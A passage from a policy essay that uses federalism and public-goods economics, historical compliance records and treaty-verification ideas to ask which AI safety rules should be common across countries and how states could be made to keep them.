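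AI safety rules mostly impose costs on companies rather than on a shared budget, so overspending would be a problem mainly for common institutions, such as a testing centre that every member wanted on its own territory. But control of the rules would matter a great deal. In the example, suppose k is 0.5 and whichever jurisdiction holds power sets the uniform rule that suits it best. A would set 1.5 and B would set 4.5. Total welfare would be 6.75 in either case, well below the 8 under separate rules.

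If one side controls the authority, the uniform rule is better only when k exceeds about 0.82, compared with 0.31 under a fair-minded authority. A country deciding whether to accept a common AI regulator should therefore examine the regulator's voting rules as closely as the size of the spillovers. The Medicare breach shows that American safety effort matters to Australians, but Australians would not necessarily gain from a regulator that Washington controlled.

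### Which powers to hand over

In *International Unions* (2005), Alesina, Angeloni and Etro also asked which countries would join a union. In their model, some countries value public goods more than others, and only members share in the spillovers. Members vote by majority, so the country with the middle preference decides the policy. Countries that want a similar policy join, while those that want much more or much less of the public goods stay out. Larger spillovers make a larger union possible.

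The number of members matters as well as the size of each spillover. If each of N members contributes one unit of effort, each receives 1 + k(N − 1) units of protection, where k is the share of one member's effort that protects each other member. If k is only 5 per cent, each member of a union of 11 receives 1.5 units. A large union may therefore justify a common rule even when the spillover between any two members is small.

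Alesina and colleagues compare two ways to decide what a union does. In one, the members join without agreeing on its powers and later vote on every policy. The median country then centralises everything, and countries that foresee this refuse to join. In the other, the members first vote on a list of policies to centralise and commit to leaving the rest alone. The second union is at least as large as the first and never has more powers, and most of its members prefer it. This is a good argument for an AI treaty with a short list of powers. A government that would accept inspections of large training runs might reject a body that could later take up copyright or political speech.

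Their model also shows a drawback of floors, which they call "free riding by voting". Members who vote on a floor know that the countries keenest on protection will exceed it, so they set it low and benefit from the extra protection those countries provide. The two-jurisdiction example leaves this out because a fair-minded authority chose the floor there.

Suppose three countries value safety at 1, 2 and 4, and a fifth of each country's effort protects each of the others. These numbers are also invented, but the results follow from the paper's formulas, in which protection has diminishing returns.

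| Procedure | Effort in the two less keen countries | Effort in the keenest country |
|---|---|---|
| The union sets one uniform level | 2 | 2 |
| The union sets a floor, then countries may exceed it | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Countries act first, then the union adds the same amount for all | 1.8 | 3 |

With the floor, total effort hardly changes, but the keenest country does more than half of it and ends up slightly worse off than under the uniform rule. It might therefore vote against a floor, even though it would still be free to do as much as it liked. When countries act before the union does, all three are better off than under the uniform rule. Like Callander and Harstad's model of experiments, this result supports having American states legislate on AI before Congress does.

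A union could also subsidize its members' safety efforts by adding a fixed amount, raised from the other members, to every dollar a country spends. Alesina and colleagues found that the right rate leads every country to make the efficient effort without anyone having to know its preferences. But the members would have to vote for that rate, and they do so only if the median country's spending equals the average. A few very cautious or very careless members could make the average differ from the median.

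Enlargement is difficult for a similar reason. A majority accepts a single newcomer only if it barely shifts the middle of the group, though two newcomers with opposite views can enter together. A club of cautious countries might hesitate to admit one with looser standards, even when its developers are the ones that worry them most.

### When the least careful country decides the outcome

The examples so far assume that one country's effort adds to another's. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) shows that other assumptions change the result. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's protection equals the smallest effort anyone makes, as when each resident of a low island maintains a stretch of dyke and the sea comes in at the lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, everyone's protection equals the largest effort. For example, if one laboratory finds a flaw in a widely used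 program and publishes the fix, other laboratories gain little by finding it again.

The same jurisdictions, A and B, with the same costs and values, get very different results under these rules.

| How protection adds up | Welfare with separate rules | Welfare with the best uniform rule | Best possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each effort also protects the other | 8 | 9 | 9.25, from efforts of 2.5 and 3.5 |
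| Weakest link | 3 | 4 | 4, from efforts of 2 and 2 |
| Best shot | 7.5 | 4 | 8, from efforts of 0 and 4 |

Under the weakest-link rule, A stops at 1 and B has no reason to do more, because effort above the minimum protects nobody. The best uniform rule raises both to 2, and no tailored rule does better. Uniformity is the main drawback of central control in Oates's theory, but it does no harm here.

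In Oates's theory, the case for one rule weakens as A and B disagree more, but with a weakest link their disagreement creates the case. If both valued safety at 2, each would choose 2 without any authority, as long as it expected the other to do the same. Hirshleifer accordingly found that countries or people acting alone fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than in the ordinary case, and by more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports that experiments in which players contributed one after another strongly supported these predictions.

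If one developer lost control of an AI system that nobody could stop, the precautions of all the others might not prevent a catastrophe. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that scientists who met in Venice warned of "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" from loss of control or malicious use. They concluded that governments should treat AI safety as a global public good, which is roughly something that benefits every country whether or not that country has paid for it.

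Global public goods do not all work the same way. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) looks for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health. Cuts in emissions add up, so one country can partly make up for another's failure. Smallpox, by contrast, would have survived if a single country had failed to eliminate it.

AI risk probably falls between these cases. Suppose that in a given year a careless developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one has a 1 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is 10.9 per cent. Halving the careful developer's risk lowers the total only to about 10.5 per cent, while halving the careless one's lowers it to about 6 per cent. Effort by the careful developer still helps a little, and it might help more if it produced better defences. Arce and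 Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, discuss "weaker-link" goods of this kind, in which the smallest effort matters most but the others still count. Their examples include the control of computer viruses.

A country whose companies have no advanced chips and no copies of dangerous models can't yet cause this kind of accident, however lax its laws are. A common rule could start with the United States, China and the few other places with enough computing power, then spread as cheaper training methods let more countries build dangerous models. The low floors in Alesina and colleagues' model are a particular problem when safety depends on the least careful country. If members vote the floor down from 2 to 1.3 because one country will do 3.5, total effort is about the same, but the least careful country does less.

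Safety research is closer to a best-shot good. If one laboratory learned how to make a powerful model reliably obey its operators and published the method, other countries could copy it. Free-riding would therefore leave too little research overall, but requiring equal research from everyone would waste money. A shared fund for the strongest laboratories would help more. Someone would still have to get the findings to the least careful developer and make that developer use them.

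### What the evidence shows

Nobody seems to have measured k for AI. The known incidents show that it is above zero, since OpenAI's agent reached Australia from a test in the United States, but they don't show how much of a developer's safety effort protects foreigners. For some risks, we can roughly estimate k by reasoning. A precaution against a catastrophe that would kill people everywhere protects Australians about as much as it protects Americans, so k is close to 1. A check on software that ranks applicants for jobs in Utah does almost nothing for Australians, so k is close to zero.

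The size of the possible harm is slightly better documented. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants usually answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. The experts considered 24 AI risks under business as usual between 2025 and 2030, and for 18 of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 per cent or more. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable harm that is harder to measure.

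These estimates are very high, but they are judgements, and a $100 billion loss could fall entirely within one large country. The study's argument about incentives is more useful. It describes several of the most severe risks as collective-action problems, in which a developer that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to competitors while society as a whole benefits. A government that slows its whole industry faces much the same problem with other countries.

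The second quantity is disagreement, and surveys find large differences between countries in how people feel about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Australia were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of respondents in China and 39 per cent in the United States said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

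Those questions are about AI in general. Someone can welcome better medical software and still want strict tests on frontier models, so the gap between Chinese and American answers may be larger than the disagreement about catastrophic risk. No survey appears to have asked people in many countries how much growth or convenience they would give up for safer frontier models. That tradeoff is closer to what the 1 and 3 in the example represent.

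Laws may also indicate attitudes to risk. Aubrecht and Kovač, in a draft working paper titled *AI Regulation*, compare the European Union with the United States, treating comprehensive rules made in advance as a sign of risk aversion and the absence of rules as a sign of a taste for risk. They find a distinct difference between the two and expect the American approach to produce more harmful spillovers, but also more new ideas about regulation, some of which might benefit others.

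But laws are a poor measure of what people want. Americans were among the most worried in Pew's survey, yet Congress has not passed a frontier safety law, while the EU has had one since 2024. The United States has most of the companies that would pay for strict rules, and Europe has few, so part of the legal difference may reflect who bears the costs and who influences the legislature. If Australians and Americans are about equally worried, even a modest spillover would justify a common minimum for them, whatever their governments' positions.

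Governments have agreed most readily on broad statements about severe risks. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a broader declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Signing a declaration commits a government to little, so Bletchley is weak evidence that governments would all accept the same limits on training.

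### Where the line seems to fall

Because the evidence is so thin, any division of AI policy between common and separate rules is a matter of judgement. The placements below combine rough guesses about spillovers and disagreement.

| Matter | Protection for outsiders | Disagreement between governments | Rule that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing frontier models during training and testing | Nearly as great as at home | Considerable, mainly about how likely disaster is | Common minimum for every country with frontier developers |
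| Protecting model weights from theft | Nearly as great as at home | Small | Common minimum |
| Telling foreign victims about an incident | Mostly abroad | Small | Common deadline |
| Publishing the weights of powerful models | Large | Large | Common rule above an agreed level of danger |
| Political deepfakes | Some | Large, because laws on speech differ | Separate rules, with help across borders |
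| Therapy chatbots and hiring software | Little | Varies | Separate rules |

A common rule is easiest to justify for reporting incidents to foreign victims. Reporting puts little burden on a developer, almost all the benefit goes to outsiders, and no government has an obvious reason to want its own agencies told late.

Published weights are the hardest case. The least careful country again decides the outcome, but many governments without large AI companies value open models because they can run them without depending on American or Chinese suppliers. Those governments would lose a great deal under a common ban on all powerful open models. They would lose less, and have more reason to agree, if the ban covered only models that tests showed to be dangerous, for example by being able to help someone build a biological weapon.

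Some matters need both local and common rules. A company can build a therapy chatbot on a frontier model that can also break into foreign servers. Utah can set the rules for the chatbot, but how the developer contains the underlying model also affects people in Sydney. Frazier's line between state rules on use and federal rules on development is therefore a sensible place to start, although the same reasoning about spillovers also applies between countries.

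## Whether states comply without a common government

A common minimum standard for containing frontier models would protect Australians only if the governments that host the developers enforced it. Hamilton expected governments to break such agreements when there was no power above them. He was thinking of the American states of the 1780s, which left detailed records of what they promised and what they paid.

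### What the American states paid

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress sent each state a request, called a requisition, for its share of the money. According to Mount Vernon's *The Articles of Confederation*, Congress asked for $10 million between 1781 and 1787 and received $1.5 million. A table in Documenting the American South, a University of North Carolina archive, shows the early returns on a single requisition of $8 million. The states had paid about $422,000, or 5 per cent. Virginia had sent $35,710 of its $1.3 million. Delaware, North Carolina, South Carolina and Georgia had sent no money, though a note credits the last two with supplying the army in the South.

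In *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation*, the political scientist Keith Dougherty reports higher figures, with the states supplying roughly 40 per cent of the money and about half of the soldiers Congress requested. The totals probably differ because they cover different years and kinds of payment. Dougherty (2000), in *The History of State Compliance*, describes requests for men, coin, paper money and supplies, and a special paper that Congress created for the interest on its bonds. He also found that the states became less willing to pay after the war, when they could better afford it. Oliver Ellsworth, a Connecticut politician, complained that some states had paid at first but stopped when they saw others were not paying.

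It is surprising that the states paid as much as they did, because an army that defends one state also defends its neighbours, which gave each state a reason to free-ride. In *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*, Dougherty shows that under these conditions usually at most one state should contribute. He argues in *State Contributions and Private Interests* that states paid because they also got something for themselves in return. They were more likely to meet their quotas when the army was close by and when their own citizens held more of the public debt. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) examined the requests for troops and found, with one caveat, that states contributed when the army protected their own interests, and that a sense of duty to the Union explained less.

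If governments treat AI agreements the same way, the United States would probably comply with a rule against losing control of a model, because Americans would be among the victims. It would have less reason to punish a company that was slow to warn Services Australia.

Congress had no effective way to deal with a state that refused to pay. New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the requisition of 1785, according to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays’s Rebellion, 1786–1787*. The next year Congress considered charging late states 10 per cent a year and giving itself the power to collect taxes, the Tax Foundation reports, but such changes needed the consent of every state, including those that owed money. *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (Cain and Dougherty, 1999) concludes that the states had enough resources for a national army when armed farmers rebelled in Massachusetts in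 1786. Massachusetts nevertheless relied on a militia paid for largely by Boston merchants.

Sobel (1999) thinks this record is better than its reputation. He found that Congress collected a larger share of what it requested than the states, or later the new federal government, collected of their own taxes. But a high rate of collection doesn't necessarily bring in enough money. By the end of 1791, the new government had taken in about $4.4 million, nearly all of it from import duties. That was about three times Mount Vernon's figure for the previous Congress's receipts over six years. In *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, Dougherty replied to Sobel that the test is whether the states provided too little of what they all needed.

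*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation?* defends the system on other grounds, arguing that a central government is easier to restrain when it has trouble raising money. That is a reasonable argument for weak taxing power, but it would offer little reassurance if a government ignored a limit on dangerous AI training.

American states do cooperate voluntarily on other matters. Huq's *Does the logic of collective action explain federalism doctrine?* cites the Uniform Law Commission, which every state has joined and whose commercial code nearly all have adopted, and a tax commission with 47 member states. In most of these cases a state has little to gain by cheating, because businesses that trade across state lines benefit when laws match. A pact among nine north-eastern states to cut carbon emissions from power plants is a better parallel to AI, because each state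 pays for cuts that mostly benefit others. Huq suggests that their leaders joined to please voters who cared about the environment. He accepts that cheating in voluntary arrangements can be hard to detect or punish.

### Why large agreements come apart

Unlike the thirteen states, which already belonged to a union, a country can refuse to sign a treaty. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett asked which environmental agreements would last if nobody could force a country to join or stay. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

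A simple version of one of his cases has ten identical countries. Each unit of effort by any country is worth 1 to every country, and an effort of q costs the country that makes it q²/2. A country that considers only itself does 1 unit. In an agreement with k members, each member does k units, because it counts the benefit to all k members.

| Members | What each member gets | What a member would get by leaving |
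|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A country that leaves the group of ten cuts its own effort from 10 units to 1, which saves it 49.5. The other nine each cut theirs by only 1, because they still gain by cooperating among themselves. Total effort falls from 100 to 82, so the country loses 18 in protection but is still 31.5 better off. Only an agreement with two or three members gives nobody a reason to leave, and a fourth country would not join the three.

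Those three countries capture about 12 per cent of what all ten could gain by cooperating. The limit stays at three even with a hundred countries. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, Barrett found that large agreements could last, but only where full cooperation would add little to what countries would do on their own.

This is less discouraging for AI than for climate change, because an agreement between just two countries, the United States and China, would cover most frontier developers. It becomes a greater problem as cheaper training lets more countries build dangerous models. Countries that leave Barrett's agreements only save money, whereas a country that leaves an AI agreement might also gain a military lead. On the other hand, a government would see no gain in starting a race it expected to end in catastrophe, so much depends on whether both governments believe in the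 danger.

### Why the Montreal Protocol lasted

Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and production of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer has almost ended. Barrett's reasoning implies that the protocol should have struggled, because every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up those chemicals.

The Montreal Protocol made staying out expensive by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from non-members from 1990, and stop exporting to them from 1993. They also agreed to refuse listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member was exempt from these bans only if it showed that it met the protocol's limits. As membership grew, non-members had fewer places to buy the chemicals or sell their refrigerators.

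In the example with ten countries, suppose a country outside the agreement loses 4 in trade for each member. A country that left the group of ten would lose 36 from the nine remaining members and end up with 45.5 instead of 81.5, so it would do better to stay and keep its 50. The penalty would also make each outsider want to join, however few members there were at the start. This assumes that members can cut off trade without losing anything themselves, which was also a difficulty for Nordhaus's climate clubs.

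Trade measures were only part of the reason. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol's original target, a 50 per cent cut, would bring the United States benefits of about $1.4 trillion, at a cost of $21 billion, even if no other country did the same. The United States, the largest economy, therefore did not need the threat of trade measures. Developing countries got extra time to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to pay their additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

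In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical whose production should have ended by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. The following year another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again. Scientists detected the breach without entering a factory because the chemical drifted to their instruments, whereas an illegal AI training run gives off nothing comparable except heat.

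AI chips are the closest equivalent to the controlled chemicals. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so a small group of governments could deny them to outsiders. This threat will weaken as China improves its own chips.

### What inspectors can check

Inspectors could find the largest data centres without much help from the host government. The most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that it contained $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If the trends continued, the leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips and need 9 gigawatts. The research institute Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images and permits, as its *AI data centers* explains. In November 2026 it published a study of a Huawei data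 centre in China. American and Chinese intelligence agencies can presumably do this better than a research institute using public records.

Governments could also count new chips by inspecting the factories and recording how many leave and where they go. Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to find. To locate them, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records and compulsory reporting with power consumption data, tips from whistleblowers and spying.

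Inspectors can check a declared training run by sampling it. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the calculations and sees whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. If a developer has falsified the records for 5 per cent of the intervals, an inspector who repeats 60 intervals has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the false records. The method works only on runs and chips that the inspector knows about.

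Small clusters are the first serious difficulty. A site with 300 H100s would cost about $9 million at 2025 prices. Colossus used roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, so the site would need as much electricity as about 375 households, less than many ordinary factories use. At full speed, it could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 calculations in about six weeks. That limit is a quarter of the computation Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. One such hidden site would therefore breach the agreement but be unlikely to lead to superintelligence. It would become more dangerous if better methods let it do the work of a much larger site.

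Those methods are even harder to police. A researcher can work out on a whiteboard a more efficient way to train models, test it on a few legal chips and keep the result secret. The MIRI draft would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce its research limits. This might work in a large American company, where a worried employee can go to a journalist or a member of Congress. An employee of a secret military project in either country would take a much greater risk by speaking out.

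Even cooperative companies currently reveal little. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described how METR prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to tie each question to that risk in advance, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and companies could redact whatever they chose before others saw them. For one exercise, METR placed a single employee inside a company, and for three weeks he could not tell his own manager what he had learned. These companies had volunteered, and a government that wanted to hide something would presumably cooperate less.

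Plan A's remedy is to publish almost all AI research. The METR employee thinks this would make breaches easy to spot, because researchers at rival companies would read it. But it would also destroy much of the companies' value and give away a large part of the American lead over China. The author expects governments will probably have to settle for outside auditors with more limited access.

### The missing 1 per cent

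Plan A argues that inspectors could check nearly all the computing power that matters. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A estimates that about 99 per cent of it is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. For a site with as much hardware as Colossus, the increase would be $7 million to $70 million.

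The 99 per cent figure is plausible for today, because companies that train large models have good reasons to keep their chips together. An agreement would change those reasons. A government that meant to cheat could start moving chips to smaller sites during negotiations, and the share in large sites would fall just as the agreement came to depend on it.

The remaining 1 per cent could also be a lot. If the world had computing power equal to 10 million H100s, 1 per cent would be 100,000. Those chips could pass 10^24 calculations in under three hours and 10^26 in about 12 days if they were all in one place, but they would be almost useless for training a single large model if they were spread over thousands of basements. The important quantity is therefore how much of the hidden computing power one owner could connect, which an estimate of the total does not measure. A connected site of 100,000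 chips would also be hard to hide from satellites, because it would need about 150 megawatts.

A hidden project of a given size is more dangerous under a ban than under a slowdown. Plan A would let declared projects continue. If ten of them equally shared the 99 per cent of computing power that is declared, each would have about ten times as much as a secret project with the remaining 1 per cent. This is why the Plan A team believes that a project built on smuggled chips could not keep up. Under the MIRI draft, no lawful project could train above 10^24 FLOP, so a secret one could overtake them all. The MIRI draft therefore needs better detection, which is one reason its limit on undeclared chips is so low.

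The cost estimate is less certain than the 99 per cent. Nobody yet sells the full set of equipment, and Kokotajlo himself urges engineers to build and test it. The estimate also excludes the largest loss, the commercial and military value of the secrets that countries and companies would give up. Even if the hardware cost ten times as much as the team expects, the total would be less than half of the $200 billion that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects for a single machine in 2030. The price of monitoring equipment is therefore unlikely to stop a deal.

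### From questions to force

Articles XI and XII of the MIRI draft deal with suspected breaches. A government that suspects another can first ask it for an explanation and bring in the Coalition Technical Body to help settle the matter. If that fails, members can impose sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they can sabotage or destroy the hardware by cyberattack or military force, and in an emergency they need not try everything else first. These measures can also apply to countries that never joined. Members would agree in advance not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression.

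Critics can fairly say that this invites war. A country that never signed the agreement has not consented to being bombed under it. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A government might also strike on mistaken intelligence, or use a suspected training run as an excuse to wreck a competitor's industry. The promise not to retaliate would itself be a promise between governments, and nobody could force a country that had just lost its data centres to keep it.

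A further problem, suggested by attacks on nuclear sites, is that force may delay a project and still leave outsiders knowing less about the next one. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

MIRI's team would reply that superintelligence could kill everyone, so a rule against it must be backed by more than formal protest. The team also wants potential violators to know the consequences in advance, which might make a strike unnecessary. The threat of a strike is fairly credible against a small country but much less so against the United States or China, since both have nuclear weapons and neither could safely bomb the other's data centres. The draft therefore leaves the choice Hamilton described, between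 tolerating disobedience and going to war, for the two members that matter most.

Better inspection reduces the need for force. Suppose a government would gain 100 from a successful secret project, but would gain nothing and face a penalty if others caught it in time. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 100 to deter it. With a 90 per cent chance, a penalty of about 11 is enough, and with a 99 per cent chance, about 1, so sanctions might suffice. But if the government hoped for a breakout, in which it gained a decisive AI advantage before anyone could respond, it might value success at 10,000. The penalty would then have to exceed 100 even with a 99 per cent chance of detection. Monitoring can therefore replace threats for most ordinary breaches, but not reliably for a breakout, which is the breach MIRI fears most.

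### Late laws in the European Union

The European Union is a test of whether a common authority with courts gets better results. Many of its laws are directives, which require member governments to pass national laws by a deadline. In 1997 the average member state was late on about 6 per cent of the directives on the EU's single market. In recent years the figure has usually been around 1 per cent. That is far better than the American states' record under the Articles of Confederation, although passing a law on time doesn't prove that officials apply it.

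Compliance is worse with new directives. Governments had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, into national law. Six weeks later the European Commission opened cases against 23 of the 27 EU members for being late. Most such delays end without a fine, and fines can take years. In March 2025 the Court of Justice fined five countries over a whistleblower protection directive that was due by December 2021. Germany had to pay €34 million. If states were similarly late in adopting a rule on training frontier models, developers could train several generations of models in the meantime.

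When a member refuses to comply, the EU can withhold money from it. In June 2024 the EU's court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for defying an earlier judgment on asylum. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary. The American Congress of the 1780s depended on the states for money and had little to withhold from them. An AI agreement could copy the EU by giving members something valuable each year, such as new chips, that the others could stop supplying if a member refused to comply.

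Compliance may be high partly because the promises are easy to keep. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries keep most treaties because most treaties require little more than the countries would have done anyway. EU governments also help to write the directives and can weaken them before adoption. The EU's record would therefore be a better guide to whether states would obey a duty to report incidents than to whether they would obey a ban on training.

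Many governments missed the AI Act's August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities. The Act's duties on companies that make general-purpose models still took effect that month, because they bind the companies directly. This supports Hamilton's preference for law that acts on persons, at least as a way to avoid delay.

Direct federal law still needs enough officers to enforce it. US federal law prohibits recreational cannabis, yet about half the states allow it, and the federal government has never had enough agents to police millions of users without the states' help. A federal regulator of frontier AI would have to watch perhaps a dozen companies and could station an inspector in each.

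## Whether a right to leave strengthens or weakens a union

A government that dislikes a common regulator's orders may try to leave the union instead of obeying them. American states cannot lawfully do this. In *Texas v. White* (1869), after the Civil War, the Supreme Court held that Texas had never legally left the United States. Members of the European Union and parties to most treaties can leave. The founders of an AI agreement would have to decide whether to allow exit, and scholars disagree about whether a right to leave strengthens or weakens a union.

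### The case against a right

The Soviet constitution guaranteed its republics a right to secede. As the Soviet Union fell apart and Eastern European countries drafted new constitutions, Sunstein's *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991) advised against copying that clause.

Sunstein, an American legal scholar, expected that a right to secede would invite blackmail. A region that the others needed could threaten to leave whenever it lost a vote, and win concessions unrelated to its grievance. Ordinary budget disputes would become disputes about whether the country should exist. Members would also be slower to make sacrifices that bring benefits only after many years. For example, a province has little reason to help build a port next door if the port may soon be in a foreign country. Sunstein preferred to protect minorities through federalism, checks and balances, entrenched rights and courts.

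Chen and Ordeshook (1994), in *Constitutional secession clauses*, offer an explanation of how a ban on secession could deter a member from leaving even though it is only words on paper. In their model, a disadvantaged member of a union of three decides whether to leave, and the other two decide whether to punish it. In one stable outcome, the member leaves and nobody punishes it. In the other, it stays because it expects punishment. A clause in the constitution can settle which outcome everyone expects.

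A constitution that is vague about secession may be worse than one that clearly bans or permits it. Ginsburg (2019) found that ambiguity lets secessionist movements gather support, but leads to more violence without improving their chances of success. The disputes over Catalonia in Spain and Kurdistan in Iraq fit this pattern. The finding is a reason to settle the question when drafting a constitution, but it doesn't show whether to ban secession or permit it.

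### How the threat to leave limits a majority

The economists James Buchanan and Roger Faith argued in 1987 that threats to secede protect minorities. In their model, a majority controls taxation and can spend the money on itself. A group that pays too much can secede and provide its own public services, so the majority has to keep taxes low enough to make staying worthwhile.

Suppose a region's fair share of the cost of national defence is 10 a year, and the region would have to spend 20 to defend itself equally well alone. If it cannot leave, the majority might tax it 40 and keep the extra 30. If it can leave at no other cost, the majority can tax it no more than 20.

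The majority still gains 10, and it could take more if the union were more valuable to the region. Rota-Graziosi (2006), in *The Theory of `Internal Exit', a comment on Buchanan and Faith (1987)*, corrects the original model for neglecting the effect of separation on markets, and so on private incomes. If a new border would also cost the region 15 in lost trade, the majority could tax it 35 before it left. A right to secede therefore protects a region least in a closely integrated union, where leaving costs the most.

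When a region threatens to leave and the majority gives it better terms, the threat can be both what Sunstein calls blackmail and what Buchanan and Faith see as protection. Whether it is an abuse depends on whether the earlier terms were fair.

### A bargain between unequal members

A right to leave may also determine whether a union forms. *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* (Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner, 2025) models two states deciding whether to unite. The following example uses the model's rules with invented figures.

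Each state produces 10 a year alone, and together they would produce 24. Each year one state controls the union's government and proposes how to divide the 24. The other can accept, or refuse and cause a deadlock that leaves each state with 7. If the constitution allows secession, the state out of power can also leave. Each state then loses 1 in the first year and produces 10 a year afterwards.

Suppose the dominant state is in power 80 per cent of the time. Without a right to leave, the state in power keeps 17 and offers the other 7, which is as much as the other could get by refusing. The weaker state would average 9 a year, less than it has alone, so it refuses to join. The dominant state loses as well, because it stays at 10 instead of averaging 15 in the union. It could promise a fairer division in advance, but nothing would make it keep the promise once the union existed.

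If the weaker state has a right to leave, it will leave when offered only 7, so the dominant state has to offer about 8.3, assuming that both states value next year's output at 90 per cent of this year's. The weaker state then averages 10.1 and the dominant one 13.9, so both want to join. The weaker state never leaves, because the dominant one always offers enough to keep it.

A right that is expensive to use does less good.

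| Cost of leaving | Largest share of years the dominant state can hold power before the weaker one refuses to join |
|---|---|
| No right to leave | 70 per cent |
| 2 | 78 per cent |
| 1 | 88 per cent |
| 0.5 | 93 per cent |

If the dominant state holds power only 60 per cent of the time, the right to leave changes nothing, because the weaker state expects its own turn soon enough to accept 7 in the meantime. In a more productive union, power has to be more lopsided before the right matters.

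Leventoglu and colleagues accept that fairer voting rules, such as equal seats for small states in an upper house, can also protect a minority from abuse. But a right to leave doesn't depend on a court, and its drafters need not foresee every future abuse. It also lets a minority opt out without imposing its own policy on the majority. Its main weakness is that leaving harms the member that leaves, so the threat to leave deters only serious abuse.

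Their historical examples support the first half of the argument, that weaker groups ask for a way out, better than the second. Burma's smaller ethnic groups demanded a right to secede before they would join a federation, and its 1948 constitution included one. Ethiopia's 1994 constitution also includes one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Secession* suggests that the Ethiopian government may have offered it as an inducement to join. But the right did little to restrain the central government in either country. Burma's army took power in 1962 and ended that constitution, and Ethiopia fought a civil war in its Tigray region from 2020 to 2022.

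The rarity of secession clauses is weak evidence against them. Leventoglu and colleagues count only four national constitutions with an explicit one. They suggest that other unions needed such a clause but never formed, because the weaker members didn't believe the stronger ones would let them leave. Many federations also began through conquest rather than consent.

A sovereign state is much harder to hold against its will, so a promise to let it leave is easier to believe. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* counts exit clauses, along with vetoes, as a main reason weaker states join international bodies. It gives the example of the International Monetary Fund, which a member can leave on the day its written notice arrives. *Exit Clauses in Federal Systems* reports a similar argument by the political scientist Martijn Huysmans that future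 members of a diverse and voluntary federation might insist on a right to leave.

### When no compromise keeps everyone in

In that model, the dominant state can always find an offer that saves the union if the union is worth having. Patrick Bolton and Gérard Roland showed in 1997 that there may be no such offer when regions have different incomes and must share one tax policy.

Imagined here are two regions of equal size. In the richer one, average income is 120 and the middle voter earns 108. In the poorer one, the average is 80 and the middle voter earns 48. The government taxes everyone at one rate and shares the proceeds equally, and higher taxes waste more money. If each region governed itself, the richer one would vote for a tax of 10 per cent and the poorer one for 40 per cent.

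If breaking up would cost each region 3 per cent of its income, a common tax of 15 per cent leaves the middle voter in both regions better off than separation would. If it would cost only 1 per cent, no rate works. Any tax above about 5 per cent drives out the richer region, and any tax below about 13 per cent drives out the poorer one. (These figures are invented too, but the tax formula is Bolton and Roland's.)

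In the first case, the threat to leave moderates policy, as Buchanan and Faith expected. In the second, each region's threat rules out the terms that would satisfy the other. A union whose members want very different things therefore lasts only if it brings them large benefits. Bolton and Roland also found that the wish to separate disappears when people and capital can move freely, since neither region could then keep a tax policy very different from its neighbour's.

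### When an exit option weakens its owner

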